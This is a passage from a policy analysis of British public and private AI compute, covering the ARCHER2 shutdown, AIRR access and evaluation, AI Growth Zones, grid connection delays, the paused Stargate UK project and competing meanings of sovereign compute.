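The delay matters more because UKRI decided to shut down ARCHER2, the existing national machine, in November 2026, which will leave researchers without a national simulation service of this kind for more than a year. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, called the decision inexplicable. EPCC runs ARCHER2 and so has an interest in keeping it open, but DSIT had promised stable funding that would prevent such "cliff-edges". Zenith can take some of the work, since Cambridge designed it for both simulation and AI. Parsons sees one advantage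 in the UK's slow progress, because researchers elsewhere have already adapted much of the software to run on GPUs.

### Who gets the computing time

Access to the AIRR is free, so the government has to ration it. General users can apply through an "Innovator" route, which opened in November 2025. An open call in June and July 2026 used distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. The government also has themed calls for scientific missions, which are meant to offer longer allocations, and reserves shares for the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit. DSIT kept the right to redirect capacity in a crisis such as a public health emergency.

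In June 2026 the government said it was doubling the AIRR compute available to companies backed by the Sovereign AI fund. It still has not published the size of the reserved shares. Until more capacity arrives, extra compute time for these companies has to come from idle periods or from other users.

Hazell, who works for the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, gives examples of work done on the machine. The AI Security Institute has used it with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. The start-up Prima Mente is building biological models for research on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. Hazell says another start-up, Doubleword, is running inference at 90–95% lower cost than leading providers. That comparison means little unless Doubleword's costs include the hardware and electricity, which taxpayers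 fund.

### The first evaluation

DSIT paid the consultancy London Economics £265,224 to find out whether the AIRR had improved access to compute and, through it, scientific output, skills, AI adoption and safety. The baseline evaluation of November 2026 covers only the set-up and first period of operation. Salmon reports that 43 universities had run 414 projects. About two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the effort of applying. London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure.

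There is strong evidence that the government built the machines quickly and that universities use them. The evidence on innovation is much weaker because it comes from a survey of people who had received free computing time. Some of them could have done the same work on commercial machines, and "innovations, products or services" can mean anything from a small software tool to a new medical test. It is also too early to see most of the scientific results.

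London Economics found that capacity was sufficient during the period it studied. This is hard to reconcile with DSIT's claim that public systems were routinely oversubscribed, although the AIRR was new and opened to users in stages. London Economics also saw signs that demand was approaching the machines' limits, particularly as Sovereign AI allocated more computing time. Those signs support further expansion, but they give little indication of whether the AIRR should grow fivefold or twentyfold.

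In a companion report on Britain's wider investments in AI compute, London Economics estimated a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending. At that rate, the roadmap's full £2 billion would produce £12 billion of benefits. Such estimates depend heavily on what users would have done without public machines. If a company would otherwise have rented GPUs, the public investment saved it the rent, and the whole value of its product should not be counted as a benefit. An average return is also a poor guide to expansion, because the first machines may serve the most valuable projects, leaving less valuable ones for later machines.

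The same consultancy, London Economics, had estimated an even higher return for ARCHER2. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026) put it at £8.30 per £1, with more than £4.2 billion of benefits over five years. UKRI commissioned the study, and its published findings make UKRI's decision to leave a gap between the two machines harder to defend. However, the two ratios may not be comparable, since simulation and AI produce different kinds of benefit.

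### Missing detail, ageing machines and scale

The day after the roadmap's launch, techUK (2025) welcomed the money and the long timetable but complained that DSIT had not explained how it would deliver them. It also pointed out that there was no plan for securing a reliable supply of chips. DSIT has since partly answered the first complaint by publishing a budget, a power requirement and dates for the main AIRR machine. The second is only partly resolved. The AIRR now uses chips from NVIDIA, Intel and AMD and will add British ones, but the government has not said how it would cope with a shortage or a sharp price rise. techUK also wanted more government help with access to commercial compute, which many of its members have an interest in selling.

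techUK was also concerned that many older systems were nearing the end of their lives. DSIT wrote in July 2025 that most public research machines would reach that point within 18 months. Some of the new capacity will therefore replace what researchers lose, so public computing as a whole will improve less than the AIRR's twentyfold growth suggests. The AIRR's Isambard-AI will itself be five years old in mid-2030, about as old as ARCHER2 was when UKRI retired it, and the roadmap does not provide money to replace it.

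Even if the AIRR reaches its target of 420 AI exaFLOPS, it will be small compared with private computing. In the annex, the government expected private users to need about 12,000 AI exaFLOPS in 2030, so the AIRR would have 3.5% as much. *UK public-sector AI compute* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the leading US data centres had the equivalent of 4.1 million H100 chips in April 2026, or about 16,400 AI exaFLOPS. The British target for 2030 is less than 3% of that. But the AIRR's main purpose is to support university research, and universities can do valuable research with far fewer chips than the leading AI companies use.

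## Can AI Growth Zones supply the rest, and would that capacity be sovereign?

The public supercomputers will together need less than 0.1GW, so almost all of the 6GW that DSIT wanted by 2030 would have to come from private data centres. AI Growth Zones are the government's main way of attracting them. The government had designated five zones by late 2026, but no large new data centre appears to have opened in any of them. Most of the zones look unlikely to reach their intended size by 2030, mainly because they can't get enough electricity in time.

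### What a site gets

*Delivering AI Growth Zones* (DSIT, 2025), published four months after the roadmap, identifies grid connections as the biggest obstacle and promises zones two ways around the connection queue. Zones would get priority for capacity freed when other projects drop out, and the network could reserve capacity for a zone at a particular connection point. DSIT was also exploring whether developers could build their own high-voltage lines and substations instead of waiting for the network companies.

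From April 2027, if Parliament passes the legislation in time, data centres in two of the five zones would also pay less for electricity. The discount is up to £24 per megawatt hour (MWh) in Scotland and £14 in the North East. DSIT also offered up to £16 in Cumbria, which has no zone, but nothing in Wales or southern England, where the other three zones are. DSIT's headline saving of £80 million a year for a 500MW data centre is based on the Scottish discount and on the site running at about three quarters of its capacity. The same site in the North East would save about £47 million.

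In England, ministers would fund a £4.5 million team of planning specialists to help councils, protect land for expansion and take over stalled applications. Councils would keep all the growth in business rates from a zone for 25 years. DSIT estimated this revenue at £5–10 million a year for each completed site.

In return, the government wanted each zone to reach at least 500MW, and at least one to pass 1GW by 2030. ITPro's *UK regions invited to apply for 'AI Growth Zone' status* equates 500MW to the needs of roughly two million homes. If the North East reached its planned 1.1GW and the other four zones reached 500MW each, the total would be 3.1GW. The zones could therefore meet their goals and still supply only about half of the 6GW.

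### Five zones and little new capacity

Barbour ABI, a construction data company, lists zones in South East England, North East England, North Wales, South Wales and Scotland. The Royal Geographical Society gives their main locations. The South East zone is at Culham in Oxfordshire, and the North East zone includes Cobalt Park near Newcastle and Cambois near Blyth. The North Wales zone covers sites in Anglesey and Gwynedd, and the South Wales zone follows the M4 motorway between Newport and Bridgend. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the North Wales zone would create 3,450 jobs, but that figure doesn't indicate when its sites will have power.

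The projects with the clearest public record show how far announcements have run ahead of construction, both inside the zones and elsewhere.

| Project | Growth Zone | What the companies announced | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UK, Cobalt Park | North East | Up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, perhaps 31,000 later | Paused in April 2026 |
| DataVita, Lanarkshire | Scotland | Expansion of one data centre and construction of a second | £300 million raised, work under way |
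| Nscale, Loughton | None | 50MW in early 2027, perhaps 90MW later | Main customer gone, no grid power expected before the 2030s |
| Elsham Tech Park, North Lincolnshire | None | The UK's largest AI data centre campus | Planning approval in March 2026 |

Stargate UK was the most prominent of these. OpenAI, the British data centre company Nscale and NVIDIA announced it during President Trump's state visit in September 2025. The commitment was weak from the start, because OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* said only that the company would "explore" taking the GPUs. OpenAI paused the project seven months later, citing energy costs and regulation. The Guardian then found that OpenAI had apparently never visited the project's Cobalt Park site before the announcement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

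The same investigation cast doubt on the zone's funding. According to AInauten's *OpenAI's apparent failure to visit key site raises questions over UK investment* (2026), ministers had promoted £30 billion of investment in the North East zone. Of this, £10 billion was for a separate data centre backed by the investment firm Blackstone. The other £20 billion was an estimate of what the site would need, with no committed investors. Cobalt Park also seems to have had no secured grid connection. The government replied that a taskforce was working on the zone and pointed to its planned 1.1GW.

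Even a successful Stargate UK would have filled little of that space. Nscale planned 23,040 GPUs for its 50MW site at Loughton in Essex. At the same ratio, 31,000 GPUs would need less than 70MW, or about 6% of the zone's planned capacity.

### Lanarkshire, the zone with builders on site

Lanarkshire has made more visible progress. In August 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) announced that the developer DataVita had raised enough money to expand its existing data centre, DV1, and build a second. DataVita's managing director said work was well advanced and customers had contracted for every megawatt. This is much better evidence than an investment pledge, because lenders have committed money and the developer has customers.

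However, the lenders needed help from the state. The National Wealth Fund, a publicly owned investor, guaranteed £202 million of the £300 million, so taxpayers will bear much of the loss if DataVita fails to repay the guaranteed loans. The fund's chief executive said that private finance was hard to secure for new infrastructure on this scale. The roadmap assumed that investors would pay for the data centres, but this is only partly right, even in a zone where customers have already signed up.

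The financing is also less than 4% of the £8 billion or more of private investment the Scottish government expects in the zone. Data centres typically cost around £10 million per megawatt to build, excluding chips, so £300 million would pay for about 30MW. The developer would need many more phases of this size to reach 500MW, and those phases will need their own grid capacity and customers.

### The queue for power

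New data centres in London may wait 7 to 13 years for a grid connection, compared with 3 to 7 years in other European markets, according to the Greater London Authority. DSIT said its reforms could cut the time it takes to get power by up to five years. A site with a seven-year wait could then open in 2028, but one with a 13-year wait would still open several years after 2030.

Nscale's project at Loughton shows how grid delays can affect investors. Microsoft was to be the main customer, but withdrew after grid officials said they did not expect to supply the site until the 2030s (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). Nscale blamed a London-wide grid problem and said it was looking for other sources of power. The case shows that a project with a customer, a developer and a choice of chips can still fail for lack of a grid connection. However,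 Loughton is not in a Growth Zone, so its failure does not prove that the zones' priority access is useless.

Much of the queue consists of projects that companies will never build. *AI regulation is key to Labour's climate credibility* (LabourList, March 2026) cited a warning from the energy regulator Ofgem that proposed AI data centres could need more electricity than the whole country uses at its peak. Developers often apply in several places and build in only one, so their combined applications are a poor forecast of demand. But speculative applications still delay serious ones. Ofgem is replacing "first come, first served" with a system that favours ready-to-build projects that the country needs.

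Ofgem is also working on earlier connections for data centres that agree to cut non-essential computing when the grid is under strain, as Greenberg Traurig's *The New Race for Power* explains. This suits training, which an operator can pause and resume, but is less suited to inference, which makes up most of the expected demand, because users want an immediate answer.

The grid would also have to supply more than the headline 6GW, which covers only the computing equipment. At the efficiency the government now asks of new data centres, cooling and other overheads can add up to 0.3 watts for every watt of computing. The total could reach 7.8GW, about a fifth of the country's average electricity demand in 2025.

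Loughborough University's *Scaling AI Computing and Infrastructure within Net Zero Goals* suggests that a twentyfold increase in public AI compute could raise electricity use from 5 to 100 terawatt hours a year. This estimate is much too high. All the country's data centres together now use close to 5 terawatt hours a year, and the 0.2GW of public sector demand in the evidence annex amounts to less than 2 terawatt hours a year.

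### Generating power on site

Ministers hoped developers could avoid some of the delay by generating their own power. Gas is the most realistic source for a large site before 2030, if the developer can get a gas connection and the turbines. But a 500MW data centre running continuously on an efficient gas plant would emit about 1.6 million tonnes of CO₂ a year, which conflicts with DSIT's promise of low-carbon power.

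Solar panels and batteries can reduce how much power a site takes from the grid, but can't easily replace the grid. British solar farms produce about a tenth of their maximum output on average, so supplying 500MW would take roughly 5GW of panels, and batteries could not store the summer surplus until winter. Wind farms produce a larger share of their maximum output, but need suitable land close to the data centre.

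Small modular reactors will almost certainly supply no power by 2030, the roadmap's deadline. The UK has none in operation, and the government did not expect its first, at Wylfa on Anglesey, to generate power until the mid-2030s. They could eventually help the North Wales zone grow.

### Does expensive electricity matter?

In its evidence annex, the UK government reported that electricity cost about four times as much in the UK as in the US in 2023. But it put the yearly cost of running a data centre at £9.50 per watt in the UK and £8.40 in the US, a difference of only 13%. The difference is small because electricity is a small part of the total. At 20p per kilowatt hour, a watt of continuous power costs about £1.75 a year. Most of the rest must be chips and buildings, and chips cost much the same everywhere.

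The Growth Zone discounts would close only a small part of that 13% gap. A reduction of £24 per MWh saves about 21p per watt over a year, a fifth of the £1.10 difference. The smaller discount in the North East covers about a ninth. Companies that can train a model in any country will still find the US cheaper. The extra cost matters less for inference, because some customers will pay to keep their data in the UK or to get faster answers. High prices are therefore a disadvantage, but paying more would not let a developer avoid a ten-year wait for power.

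DSIT's promise that the discount will cost other customers nothing is also doubtful. On windy days, Scotland can generate more electricity than the lines to England can carry, so the system operator pays wind farms to switch off and other power stations to replace them. A data centre in Scotland can reduce these payments by using some of the surplus. But it also runs on calm days, when it adds to demand without saving anything. Other customers are protected only if the government limits the discount to the savings each data centre produces.

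### Planning, water and neighbours

Bird & Bird's *Reflections on the U.K. government's pledge to turbocharge the data centre industry* notes that data centres of any size in England fell outside the national system for approving major infrastructure, so local councils decided whether to approve them. In October 2025 ministers proposed letting developers ask to use the national system, according to techUK's *Government Statement published on Recognising Data Centres as Nationally Significant Infrastructure*. DSIT also hoped to cut decision times under that system from 18 months to 12. Barbour ABI found in 2026 that approvals in most zones were still slower than the government had promised. Elsham was approved despite being outside the zones, which suggests that designation is not essential for approval.

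Faster approval gives residents less time to object, and opposition is growing. In September 2026, people in Bideford, Devon, protested against a proposed 850-acre AI data centre (Carbonez, 2026, *Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance*). The growth minister responded in November that building would continue because data centres are "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

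Burnham's government has also tried to offer communities something in exchange. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published in October, set out tests that "strategic" data centres must pass to qualify for extra government help. Developers must agree a plan for local investment, pay for the energy costs they create and publish their energy and water use each year. They should also reuse waste heat where practical and limit their use of public water supplies, for example by using closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water. Other data centres are only encouraged to meet the tests.

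Annual reporting would be particularly useful, given the errors in DSIT's water and emissions forecasts. Closed-loop cooling doesn't evaporate water, but it usually needs more electricity, which is the scarcer resource at most of these sites.

### Too many plans?

In *A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda*, Critch and Luke (2025) blame problems like these on almost ten years of "hyperactive incrementalism", in which governments kept launching ambitious AI plans that changed little, then replaced them before anyone had properly evaluated the results. They argue that this has left the UK with fragmented institutions and inadequate infrastructure, and they trace the pattern from Theresa May's industrial strategy through the plans of Boris Johnson and Rishi Sunak to Labour's.

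Events since the article appeared partly support its argument. DSIT lasted only a year after it published the roadmap, and developers got one set of terms in November 2025 and another in October 2026. But the 6GW figure and the Growth Zones both survived the change of prime minister, and the AIRR has kept its target. The argument also explains the cancellation and revival of the Edinburgh supercomputer better than it explains the shortage of grid connections, which affects factories and housing too. A more consistent AI policy would not have got the missing power lines built.

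*What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?* (Critch and Luke) argues that growth from AI could widen regional inequalities, because AI companies and the industries that use AI most are concentrated in London and the South East. Putting four of the five zones elsewhere may do little to prevent this, since data centres employ few people once they are running, and firms in London can use a data centre in Lanarkshire without moving there. DSIT has offered each zone £5 million to help local organisations adopt AI, which targets the right problem but is a small sum for a whole region.

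### Two meanings of sovereign

DSIT used "sovereign" in two ways. In the roadmap, sovereign compute is capacity located in the UK and aligned with national goals. In the annex, DSIT limits the term to capacity the government owns or directly controls, and warns that data may still be exposed at UK sites run by foreign companies. An American company's data centre in a Growth Zone could meet the roadmap's definition but would not meet the annex's. Depending on the definition, the UK could have several gigawatts of sovereign compute in 2030 or less than a tenth of a gigawatt.

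The strongest argument for the looser definition is cost. At £9.50 per watt, 6GW would cost about £57 billion a year to run, while the roadmap's public budget is £2 billion in total. The government can't own capacity on that scale. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*, published in July 2025, made the case for private money, arguing that companies would invest up to $5 trillion in AI infrastructure worldwide over a decade and that "modest outlays" on energy, together with planning and regulatory reform, would bring tens of billions of pounds of it to the UK. The institute was right that energy, planning and regulation were obstacles, but its view that they would be cheap to remove looks optimistic after Loughton.

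DSIT took a similar position in its plan for the zones, calling its approach "pragmatic not isolationist". Some work could run in allied countries, as long as the UK could act independently where it mattered most. This is sensible in principle, but DSIT did not specify which work mattered most, so it is impossible to tell how much independent capacity the country needs.

Opponents worry about who makes the decisions. Shearer and Davies, writing in the journal *Renewal*, argue that the AI Opportunities Action Plan was "either blind or resigned" to the market power of a few AI firms. OpenAI, for example, marketed Stargate UK as part of a programme to help countries build sovereign AI, then paused it for its own commercial reasons. Foreign law is another risk, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities require American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored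 in another country. Such an order could cover data stored in Wales if an American company holds the data and the keys to it.

British ownership does not remove the dependence on American companies either. Nscale is British, but Patrizio reports that Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of its contracts, and it planned to fill Loughton with NVIDIA chips. Isambard-AI meets the annex's stricter test because it is publicly funded and run by a British university, but all of its GPUs are American designs too.

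Owning compute still gives the UK time to adapt if foreign supply is cut off. If the US stopped exporting AI chips to the UK, Isambard-AI would keep running, and the lack of replacements and software support would become serious only over several years. A foreign cloud company could cut off its customers the same day. Government ownership therefore makes most sense for services that could not survive a sudden interruption, such as defence or critical parts of the NHS. For ordinary business use, a choice of several foreign suppliers is probably enough.

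There are also options between owning a data centre and only hosting one. The government could give a private site priority access to the grid in return for reserving a share of its capacity for emergencies, or require a British organisation to hold the encryption keys for public data. HM Treasury has moved some way in this direction by making "Strengthen Britain's security" one of the Covenant's five tests. It also warned that the UK must not rely "almost entirely on other countries" for AI data centres, but foreign-owned data centres in the UK would address that concern because it is about location.

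### British chips

Starmer's sovereign compute strategy of June 2026 included £1.1 billion for the chip industry and aimed to reduce dependence on foreign hardware. The government's orders for the next AIRR supercomputer may help British chip designers more than grants would, because other buyers are reluctant to rely on a chip that nobody has used at scale. The Covenant extends this approach to private developers, who should prioritise UK suppliers and make a "meaningful contribution" to British AI hardware. If HM Treasury enforces this, private developers could provide a far larger market than the AIRR, whose new machine will draw at most 30MW, or 0.5% of the 6GW.

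The condition would be difficult to enforce, though. Developers choose chips to suit their customers, and most AI software already runs well on NVIDIA's. If ministers require large numbers of unproven British chips, investors may build elsewhere, but a token purchase would achieve little.

Even if British chip designs succeed, other countries could still interrupt the UK's supply of chips. The UK has no factory that can make the most advanced processors, so its designers rely on foreign manufacturers, as NVIDIA does. A strong British chip designer would still give the government more influence, because other countries would need something from the UK.
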